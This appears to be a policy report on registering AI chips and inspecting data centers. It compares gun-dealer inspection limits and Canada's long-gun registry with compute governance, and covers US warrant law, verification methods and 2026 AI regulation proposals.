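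The people who first promoted the right to compute were mostly libertarians and cryptocurrency enthusiasts, and several of them worried openly about a few giant firms controlling AI. A right-to-compute law can protect both Meta's data center and a hobbyist's server, much as limits on gun-dealer inspections protect both large chains and one-person shops.

Supporters have also tried to interest gun owners. Ammon compared the right to compute to the Second Amendment. In NRA Women's article *Women for Gun Rights’ Alexis Wilkins Discusses Montana’s “Digital Second Amendment”*, a gun-rights advocate praises Montana's law because it protects design files and 3D printers. Such appeals could bring a large and well-organised group into arguments about computing. But printing gun parts at home requires only an ordinary computer, which none of the main chip registry proposals would cover.

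## What an annual inspection limit would mean for data centers

If Congress limited routine inspections of data centers to one every twelve months, as it does for gun dealers, a company could train a prohibited model between visits, knowing in advance that no routine inspection would take place. Inspectors might still discover the training run later, but only from records of the chips' activity, so the quality of those records would matter more than the number of visits. The US Constitution also restricts inspections without a warrant, but getting one would usually delay an inspector by days rather than a year.

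### What inspectors would look for

Counting chips is the easiest job for inspectors. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of ways to check compliance with limits on AI training, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought governments could begin physical counts within a year. Inspectors could check a sample of chips against the operator's declaration. They could also install cameras and watch the exits so that nobody could move chips out between visits.

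A correct count shows that the chips are there, but not what they have been used for. Inspectors would need a log of every job the chips ran to find that out. The log of a training run would contain everything needed to repeat it, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model at different stages. Inspectors could repeat a few short stretches on other machines and see whether the results matched. The company would have to trust those machines with some of its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the method was one to five years away.

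A matching log proves that the declared work happened, but the company could have left a job out. Inspectors would add up the work they had verified and compare it with the most the chips could have done in the same period. The company would pass if too little chip time was left over for a prohibited run.

The legal limit determines how exact this sum has to be. Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed. A run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, would use about 79 percent of the year's capacity, so inspectors could rule it out by accounting for a little over a fifth of the chips' time. A run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would use 0.8 percent, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the chips' time.

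That would be hard even with an honest operator. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a company might declare a run of 10^25 operations when its chips had performed 1.5 times as many. A dishonest company could hide other work in the difference.

Inspectors who cannot see the code have less evidence of what the chips are doing. Training a model and running a finished one use power and network connections differently, but Scher and Thiergart think a company could disguise training by making it about 20 percent slower. They prefer limiting the connections between chips. If a data center divides its chips into groups of, say, 128 with only slow links between them, the groups can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cabling without reading code. The method would not suit a site allowed to do some large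 training runs, and better techniques for training across slow links could defeat it.

Scher and Thiergart assumed the cheater was a government willing to spend billions of dollars. A company hiding a run from its own government would probably have less money, and its employees could report it.

### How much training fits between visits

The figures below are illustrative and were calculated for this report. Suppose a prohibited run takes 100 days. In that time, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, or 35 times the draft treaty's ceiling. If routine inspections were limited to one every twelve months, a company could finish three such runs between inspections.

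If there were no limit and inspectors arrived unannounced at random times, on average *r* times a year, a visit yesterday would not make a visit tomorrow less likely. The chance of at least one visit during a 100-day run would then be 1 − e^(−100*r*/365). The table also shows runs of three days, roughly how long 10,000 H100s would need to reach the treaty's ceiling, and 30 days, roughly how long 1,000 would need.

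| Length of run | 1 visit a year on average | 4 visits | 12 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 30 days | 8% | 28% | 63% |
| 100 days | 24% | 67% | 96% |

Random timing helps even if the regulator can't make more visits. One random visit a year has a 24 percent chance of interrupting a 100-day run, while under the annual limit a recently inspected company can be sure that no routine visit will interrupt it. If the regulator visited as rarely as ATF visited gun dealers in 2023, about once every nine years, the chance would be 3 percent.

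These numbers are optimistic because an inspector who arrives during a prohibited run may not recognise it. If inspectors recognised the run on only half of such visits, twelve visits a year would be as effective as six with perfect recognition, and the chance of catching a 100-day run would fall from 96 to 81 percent.

Short runs are a bigger problem. Even monthly visits would miss a three-day run nine times out of ten, so a regulator trying to catch one in progress would need people or equipment at the site all the time. Scher and Thiergart suggest continuous monitoring if routine visits would be too infrequent. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, at least until chips had tamper-proof built-in monitoring.

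### Finding a run after it has ended

Supporters of an annual limit can reasonably reply that an inspector does not have to arrive during the run. If the logs are complete and hard to falsify, one visit a year could reveal every run since the previous visit. Even monthly visits may reveal less than that if the company can rewrite its logs.

Inspections of gun dealers also depend on the dealers' books, but inspectors can check those books against the stock. If a dealer secretly sells a gun and leaves it in the books as stock, an inspector can discover months later that it is missing. After a prohibited training run, every chip is still in its rack, so inspectors can't detect the run by counting chips and will have to rely on the logs or on data the company forgot to delete.

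A regulator could make the logs harder to falsify by taking them out of the company's control. Scher and Thiergart describe a sealed box containing the AI chip and a secure processor. The processor would record samples of the chip's memory and could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with the box. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until something like this exists, an annual limit would leave the regulator relying heavily on the company's honesty.

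Even if the logs are perfect, a company can copy a finished model to other machines long before an inspector reads about the training run. Finding the run ten months later may be enough if the government mainly wants to deter companies with fines, but it is much too late if the government thinks the model itself is dangerous.

Nuclear inspections suggest that checking declared sites is also not enough. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how international inspectors regularly check countries' declarations of nuclear material, using measurements and surveillance equipment at the sites. An early version of this system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to find secret ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then made it easier to investigate suspected sites, and the stronger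 system has had no known major failure.

Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system for AI and giving officials the authority to close its gaps quickly. A statutory yearly cap on inspections would make that harder because, except in criminal investigations, inspectors could not visit more often until Congress changed the law.

### When officials can inspect a business without a warrant

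Under the Fourth Amendment, an official would normally need a warrant or the owner's consent to inspect a data center. ATF can inspect gun dealers without a warrant because the Supreme Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries.

The main test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for the licence and the record of vehicles that state law required. Burger had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from cars and parts, checked the numbers against a police computer and found that some of the items were stolen. Inspectors would check chips against a registry in much the same way.

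The Court upheld the search by six votes to three. It said that officials may inspect a closely regulated business without a warrant if the inspections meet three conditions:

- a substantial government interest lies behind the regulation;
- the regulation needs inspections without a warrant in order to work;
- the law is an adequate substitute for a warrant, meaning that it tells owners to expect inspections, defines what inspectors may examine, and limits their discretion over time and place.

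Burger objected that New York's law did not limit the number of visits. The Court answered that such a limit is relevant but not essential, so Congress could allow frequent inspections of data centers without breaking this rule. Justice William Brennan warned in dissent that the majority had treated "the barest of administrative schemes" as close regulation, and that few businesses would avoid being classed as closely regulated.

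The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record information about their guests and show it to the police on demand. Police could arrest a hotel owner who refused. The Court struck down the requirement to show the records, by five votes to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral official review a demand before they faced a penalty. It left the duty to keep the records in place.

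The city argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Court replied that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards) and that hotels were not "intrinsically dangerous". It added that ordinary rules about licences, taxes and clean linen did not make hotels closely regulated. On the day of the ruling, Little wrote in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that the decision appeared to restrict the earlier doctrine.

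Google and Gun Owners of America both filed briefs supporting the hotels. Google argued that if such general rules made an industry closely regulated, almost any business would qualify, and the Court cited Google's brief on that point. A cloud company's customer list is a lot like a hotel's guest register, so large data-center operators would probably make the same argument.

### Would data centers qualify?

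Data centers would probably not count as closely regulated today, since no federal law licenses people to operate AI chips or sets detailed rules for doing so. Congress could change that, and the industry's newness would not prevent it. In *Burger* the Supreme Court repeated an earlier warning that if only long-regulated industries qualified, officials could never inspect a new and hazardous industry such as nuclear power without a warrant.

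*Patel* makes the argument harder because a data center resembles a hotel, in that most of what happens inside is ordinary and a few customers may misuse it. A law allowing inspections of every building with AI chips would therefore be hard to defend. Congress would have a better chance with a law that covered only companies licensed to do very large training runs, and that also regulated their security, testing and record-keeping. Congress could not rely on the inspections alone to show that the industry was closely regulated. Brennan called that argument "obvious bootstrapping", and Los Angeles did not make it in *Patel*.

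The first of the three conditions would be fairly easy to meet if Congress had already banned some kinds of training. In *Burger*, the Court accepted reducing car theft as a substantial interest, and preventing developers from building a dangerous model would presumably be at least as important.

The second condition is harder to meet. In *Burger* the Court thought surprise was crucial because stolen cars pass quickly through junkyards. Moving thousands of chips takes much longer, so surprise adds little when inspectors count chips. Surprise matters more when they check the logs, which a company could edit in minutes. But the Court was not persuaded when Los Angeles warned that hotels would falsify their registers if they had time. It said police could get a warrant without telling the hotel, or guard the register until a judge had ruled.

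Congress could meet the third condition with careful drafting. The mining law that the Court upheld in Donovan v. Dewey (1981) required at least four inspections a year at underground mines, which made it harder for officials to single out particular owners. The Los Angeles ordinance set no comparable standard. Inspections could also be random, as long as a computer drew the sites and dates so that inspectors had no say in them.

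A court might therefore allow inspections without a warrant at a small group of licensed developers, but probably not at every data center. State inspectors could face stricter rules. In People v. Scott (1992), for example, New York's highest court rejected the warrant exception for closely regulated industries under the state constitution.

### Warrants, licence conditions and court review

A regulator may not need the exception. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Supreme Court required warrants for workplace safety inspections but made them easier to get than criminal search warrants. Inspectors don't need evidence of a violation if they show that they chose the business under a neutral general plan. A random schedule for data centers would fit this rule well. A judge can also issue the warrant without notifying the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise. This looks like the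 safest route for routine inspections, though it requires some paperwork.

Congress could instead make consent to inspections a condition of a licence. The Court relied partly on this idea in Biswell, the gun-dealer case. But it struck down the Los Angeles hotel ordinance even though every business in the city needs a licence. A licence condition would therefore be most reliable in industries that already count as closely regulated, where the government needs it least. A company that signs an inspection agreement in return for a government contract would have less reason to object to inspections.

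For logs and other records, the regulator could send an administrative subpoena, a written demand that the company can challenge before a judge. Officials can issue these subpoenas without suspecting a violation, and a 2002 Justice Department report counted about 335 federal powers to issue them. If a challenge delayed access by two weeks, that would be 14 percent of a 100-day training run, while a twelve-month limit protects three whole runs from inspection. The delay would do little harm to an inspection of past training if officials could secure the logs during the dispute.

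None of these routes settles what inspectors may copy or who may see it. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expect companies to resist even limited monitoring, and mention Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI open a suspect's iPhone. They suggest that monitors collect only limited information, such as snapshots of a model or whether a run crossed a threshold, and not the training data. But repeating part of a run requires its training data. Scher and Thiergart propose repeating it in a data center that both sides trust and reporting only whether the results match. That would considerably reduce the conflict if such a facility existed.

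### Proposals and powers in 2026

The main American proposals of 2026 focus on AI developers and their models rather than chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes this among five principles for federal legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and limits on the speed of AI development.

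Nolan (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, that Anthropic had agreed to admit outside evaluators permanently. Some had started work by November. Amodei says a White House accord has advocated similar steps across the industry. But his legislative proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

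Embedded evaluators would avoid the timing problem because they could hear about a training run before it started, unless the people planning the run hid it from them. Evaluators in a company's offices might never learn about an undeclared cluster elsewhere, so they would not replace a count of chips.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that leaked in October, would require less. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each lab and its most advanced models "periodically". Labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of certain disasters would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

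The draft bill uses a threshold of 10^25 operations and a $500 million revenue test, and would let courts halt a model for 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates attacked it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

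Article 92 of the EU's AI Act sets no limit on how often the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model, but it does not provide for visits to data centers. The Commission may evaluate a model when a company's documents are insufficient to show compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. Officials can ask for access to the model through a software interface, or for its source code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to carry out these evaluations, restrict the sale of models and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

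| Proposal or power | Access to the site | How often | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gun-dealer rule, applied to data centers | Yes | Once in twelve months | None for a routine visit; extra visits for criminal investigations |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Yes, including the chips | Ongoing | None at declared sites; challenge inspections to help find hidden chips |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Yes, inside the company | Ongoing | None |
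| Leaked Anthropic bill | Assessments of labs and models, not chip counts | "Periodically" | None for a routine assessment |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access to the model, not the building | No fixed limit | Insufficient documents or a systemic risk |

Only the draft treaty would have inspectors check the chips themselves, and no government has adopted it. The other measures apply mostly to developers that regulators already know about. A company that secretly trained a model on undeclared chips could avoid all of them as long as nobody found the chips.

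## How far the comparison between guns and AI chips holds

The gun cases are a good warning about a chip registry that covers small clusters or home computers, but a weak one about a registry of large data centers. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and American voters in 2026 were more inclined to restrict data centers than to defend them. Those companies could still delay or weaken a registry law, but they lack a mass movement like the one that supports gun owners.

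As an argument, the warning from gun history has three premises:

- Lists of private property make owners afraid of later restrictions.
- A motivated group can turn that fear into lasting legal limits on the government.
- Owners of AI chips are such a group, or will become one.

If all three are true, a government that tries to register chips may end up with a law forbidding it to do so.

### When a list makes owners afraid

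American governments keep lists of cars, houses and aircraft, and few owners expect to lose their property as a result. Gun owners worried about a list because some politicians wanted to ban some guns. People seem to fear a registry when they think somebody wants to restrict the items on it. The premise about fear is therefore too broad.

Before 1995, Canada had a register of about 1.2 million restricted and prohibited weapons, a group that includes most handguns. The long fight that followed was about extending registration to ordinary rifles and shotguns. Parliament ended that extension in 2012 but kept the older requirement.

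Chip owners have more reason to worry than car owners because a registry would help enforce limits on training. A company might also fear that the list would leak, showing competitors how fast it was expanding and thieves where its chips were. The premise therefore holds for chips, although most of these fears are about money.

### Canada's long-gun registry, 1995 to 2012

American gun owners turned their fear into lasting legal limits without needing a court to enforce a right to own guns. Congress banned a gun registry in 1986, 22 years before the Supreme Court first ruled, in District of Columbia v. Heller, that the Second Amendment protects an individual right to own a gun. Belief in that right surely helped gun owners in Congress, so chip owners, who have no similar amendment to cite, could do much worse. But Canadians have no constitutional right to own guns either, and their Parliament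 still abolished a registry.

Canada's Firearms Act of 1995 required owners to get a licence by January 2001 and to register every gun by January 2003. The government estimated that the country had 2.46 million gun owners and 7.9 million guns, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002). Alberta challenged the law in court, with support from five other provinces and two territories, and lost in June 2000. The Act still let provinces opt out of running the programme, and five did, so federal officials had to run it there.

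Canada's Justice Department had expected to spend C$119 million on its firearms programme and collect C$117 million in fees, for a net cost of C$2 million. By 2000 it was forecasting more than C$1 billion in spending and C$140 million in fees. The reported net cost had reached C$946 million by March 2005, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006). These figures cover the whole programme, including licences for owners, not just the registration of rifles and shotguns.

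Resistance explains part of the overrun. In 1999, about a year after the programme began accepting applications, only 6 percent of owners had applied for a licence. But much of the problem was clerical. Officials had predicted errors or omissions in 20 percent of licence applications and 40 percent of registrations. The real figure was about 90 percent, so they had to contact far more owners than planned. They raised their estimate of the cost of registering a first gun from C$4.60 to C$16.28. By 1999, staff had ordered more than 1,000 changes to the computer system, and two years later the government decided to replace it.

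To win owners over, the government shortened the form, let people apply online, abolished registration fees and capped spending on registration at C$25 million a year. The shorter form made the data worse because officials now relied on owners to describe their own guns. When almost 142,000 registered guns changed hands, verifiers checked them for the first time and had to correct the make of 12 percent and the serial number of 3 percent.

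By 2011 most of the money for Canada's gun registry had already been spent, so abolishing it would save little. The minister behind the repeal bill put the direct cost of registering all guns at about C$22 million a year (openparliament.ca, 2011). An opposition member complained that a government member was still talking about C$2 billion, although a police evaluation had put the cost of the long-gun registry as low as C$1.1 million (openparliament.ca). The original overrun had become a lasting argument against the registry, regardless of its current cost.

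Repealing Canada's long-gun registry still took several attempts. The Government of Canada's *Abolishing the Long-Gun Registry* (2011) lists three earlier bills since 2006. The House of Commons passed the fourth by 159 votes to 130 on 15 February 2012, and it became law on 5 April, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Ending the Long-gun Registry Act* (2012). The law also provided for destroying the registry's records, as the Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-19* explains. Parliament could create another registry, but officials would have to collect the records again.

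Canada's gun registry is strong evidence that a registry of ordinary people's property can fail even when its opponents have no constitutional right to invoke. It is weaker evidence about chips, because the worst clerical problems came from dealing with millions of people one at a time, whereas a cloud company could send one file listing 10,000 serial numbers. The Canadian programme cost roughly C$120 for each gun in the country, which is a lot for an old hunting rifle but well under 1 percent of the price of a $30,000 chip.

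### Who owns AI chips

Tens of millions of Americans own guns. Dealers, manufacturers, importers and collectors hold about 129,000 federal firearms licences between them.

AI chips have far fewer owners than guns. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from company accounts and analysts' reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share of all the AI computing power sold since 2022 at about a quarter.

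The remaining owners include Chinese companies, dozens of smaller cloud providers such as CoreWeave, businesses that buy their own machines, and national laboratories. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. The cloud companies that own the chips would therefore do most of the registering, and they could list every chip without revealing what their customers were training.

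These owners are not a mass movement. Microsoft has millions of customers and shareholders, but few of them would see a list of its chips as a list of their own property.

That could change if the rules covered smaller owners. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents of AI computing power in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The five largest owners' share leaves about 4.4 million for everybody else. A registry with a threshold of 1,000 H100s would therefore cover at most about 4,400 other owners, if each held exactly 1,000. The maximum would be about 270,000 at the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, and more than 4 million at a single H100.

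The real numbers would be much lower, because many of the other owners hold thousands of chips each. Even so, 270,000 owners would include start-ups, university departments and some determined hobbyists, who could write to their representatives about a list of their own machines. A rule that reached gaming PCs would cover many millions of households, and the premise about chip owners would then be true. Supporters of right-to-compute laws have already begun to seek support from gun owners, so a mass campaign could build on that effort.

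### Weaker legal claims and shorter lives

Chip owners have no equivalent of the Second Amendment, but they could make several other claims. They would struggle to argue that a duty to report chips takes their property, because they would keep full possession of the chips. They could also object on free speech grounds that the government may not force a company to make statements, but that objection would probably fail too, because businesses already have to file many factual reports.

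Companies have a better argument in trade secret law. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company's trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. A customer list or a map of unannounced data centers might qualify as a trade secret. Congress could still create a registry, but companies would have a remedy if officials published such data.

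Privacy claims would depend a lot on what the registry collected. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would check the chips, how they would keep the information secure, and whether showing it to the government would violate personal privacy or proprietary interests. A log of activity on a person's home computer raises all of these problems, few of which arise with the serial number of a chip in a company's data center.

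Chips also go out of date much faster than guns. ATF still uses records more than 20 years old to trace guns. The Decoder reports that by January 2026 the H100 accounted for less than 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the newer B300 accounted for more than half. Many H100s are probably still running, since revenue reflects new sales, but they make up a shrinking share of all computing power.

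This makes a late start less harmful for a chip registry than for a gun registry. Suppose the world's total computing power doubled every year and a government registered only newly made chips. After three years, the unregistered older chips would provide at most an eighth of the total. A registry of new guns would miss most guns for decades. If Congress banned a chip registry and repealed the ban ten years later, officials could catch up fairly quickly.

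Old chips would still pose some risk, though, because better training methods would let fewer of them do the same job. A regulator worried about small training runs could not ignore old chips.

### What voters think about data centers

Large chip owners have little public sympathy. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that in a June and July survey of 1,320 adults, 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent thought it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 58 percent said too little.

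Opposition to data centers was growing at the same time. In the same survey, 61 percent opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in the spring. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71 percent opposed in March 2026, compared with 53 percent who opposed a local nuclear plant. Gallup's figure is probably higher partly because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed the idea. In a larger survey, the share of Americans who thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30 percent in January to 49 percent in August (Kennedy 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*).

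People have acted on these views. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, and the number of opposition groups more than doubled to 833. In the November midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and went against the industry on all but one (Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen states but describes much the same result. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in construction.

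This hostility would probably make an inspection law easier to pass, but few voters are asking for one. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and electricity, which an inspection of training logs would not reduce. Others mentioned traffic, pollution and higher bills, and most of the remaining answers were about AI itself.

The local bans are a poor substitute for oversight of training. Four Ohio communities voted to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. A site just under that limit could run about 18,000 H100s, if each chip draws 700 watts and the rest of the building uses as much power as the chips. They could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in less than two days.

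Bans could even make inspections harder. If companies respond by building more small sites, inspectors will have more places to visit. If they build abroad, American inspectors may have no right to enter.

Public opinion could also turn against a registry that covered too much. Annenberg found that 69 percent of people expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, the worst result among the 13 areas of life in its survey. These people might welcome a check on Microsoft's data centers but still object to a government list of home computers.

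### Industry money compared with a mass movement

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections. The largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, is a group of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours regulation, together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept.

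The two networks spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. Bores lost, but he said the money had helped to make AI an issue, so his defeat may not be a clear warning to other politicians.

The industry's spending achieved less in November. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races by late October. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the PACs as changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Most of the Republicans they backed then lost, including their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Democrats did well across the country, so some of these candidates might have lost anyway.

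Money can buy advertising, but it doesn't easily produce voters who care about one issue for decades. Gun owners helped keep Congress renewing its spending ban long after most people had forgotten the 1978 proposal. Few people seem likely to base their vote on whether Oracle has to report the serial numbers of its AI chips.

Companies have other advantages. They know how the chips work, can tell a regulator that a rule is impossible to follow, and can threaten to build elsewhere. They also need to persuade only a few officials, which works especially well on deadlines, exemptions and budgets. So far chip companies have weakened the Chip Security Act but not stopped it. They therefore look less able than a mass movement to block a registry law, but they could be just as able to keep a registry from working.

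The industry is also divided. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that the United States should lead the creation of an international agency to verify how companies use computing power. Bernabei and colleagues took this as a sign that resistance might be weaker than expected. But Brockman later supported Leading the Future, which suggests some caution about such statements, since people at the same company can back very different policies.

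A chip registry would face the strongest opposition if companies and small owners allied against it. The gun industry has long benefited from customers who see rules on dealers as a threat to themselves. If a chip registry covered students and hobbyists, Meta could leave it to them to argue against the registry.

### Design choices that might reduce resistance

The gun cases give the most support to a high threshold for registration. Congress was able to create a register of machine guns and silencers in 1934 because it left out handguns, and Canada kept its register of restricted weapons after it ended its register of ordinary rifles. A chip registry that covered only holdings of, say, 100,000 H100s or more would apply to very few companies.

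The threshold would be hard to keep high. If it started at 100,000 H100s and were cut to a third each year to keep up with the better training methods that Scher and colleagues describe, it would reach about 16 in eight years. Congress could write the number into the law so that an agency could not lower it alone, but the registry would then gradually miss more of the training it was meant to detect.

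ATF mostly obeyed the limits Congress set on the use of registry data, but it broke the ban on centralizing records until auditors examined its systems. A chip law could bar officials from publishing registry entries or using them for tax enforcement, and require a warrant to link a chip to a cloud customer. It would also need regular outside audits.

Putting a chip registry's rules in a statute would make them harder to repeal and harder for an agency to expand. In 2024, Convergence Analysis thought the most likely route to a registry was an executive order, partly because Congress was gridlocked. A registry created that way would probably have ended in January 2025, along with the duty to report large clusters. A statute still does not guarantee enforcement, as the 2026 decision to stop registering silencers showed.

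If an independent body held the chip registry, the government would not have the list. The closest gun example is Access 2000, which leaves manufacturers' sales records on their own servers. A chip regulator would need broader searches than ATF's lookups by serial number, because it would be looking for large groups of chips rather than tracing a single one. The independent body could run those searches and report only clusters above the threshold.

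No gun case fully tests this arrangement, and the custodian would have to be independent. Canada relied on volunteers to check the descriptions of registered guns, and auditors found that volunteers could verify their own guns. Leaving the list with Nvidia would create a similar conflict of interest, because Nvidia would be monitoring its own customers.

A registry also needs enough inspectors, and the small number of sites helps. Visiting 500 data centers four times a year would take roughly 170 inspectors at ATF's pace of about 12 inspections per investigator a year, although data centers would probably take longer to check than gun shops. A $30 fee on each new chip would raise $30 million for every million chips sold, or about $175,000 per inspector.

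Canada also expected fees to pay for its programme, but then cut the fees to encourage owners to register. Chip buyers would be much less sensitive to a fee of 0.1 percent. Even so, Congress would be wise to guarantee the registry's funding separately. Convergence Analysis described the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which would have run the registry it proposed, as severely underfunded.

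### Why promised limits may reassure no one

Gun owners already have most of these protections, and many still don't trust the government, as the continuing dispute over ATF's archive shows. In Canada, the government cut fees, simplified forms and capped spending, but its opponents still abolished the registry later.

They had some reason to be dissatisfied, because a later legislature can repeal a limit and an administration can ignore one for years before anybody notices. A promise from the present government does little to reassure someone who mainly fears what a future one might do.

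Promises can still matter to undecided people. In the 1980s the NRA's leaders accepted a compromise on dealers' records that harder-line activists rejected, and the bill passed. Large chip companies may be easier to satisfy than either group, because they can put a price on most of their objections and sue if the government discloses their secrets. Promises also mean more when they are hard to break, for example when officials never collect the information they promise not to misuse.

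Small owners are harder to reassure, because some advocates of a chip registry expect its threshold will have to fall. These advocates could honestly promise that no agency would lower it without a vote in Congress, but they could not rule out asking for that vote.
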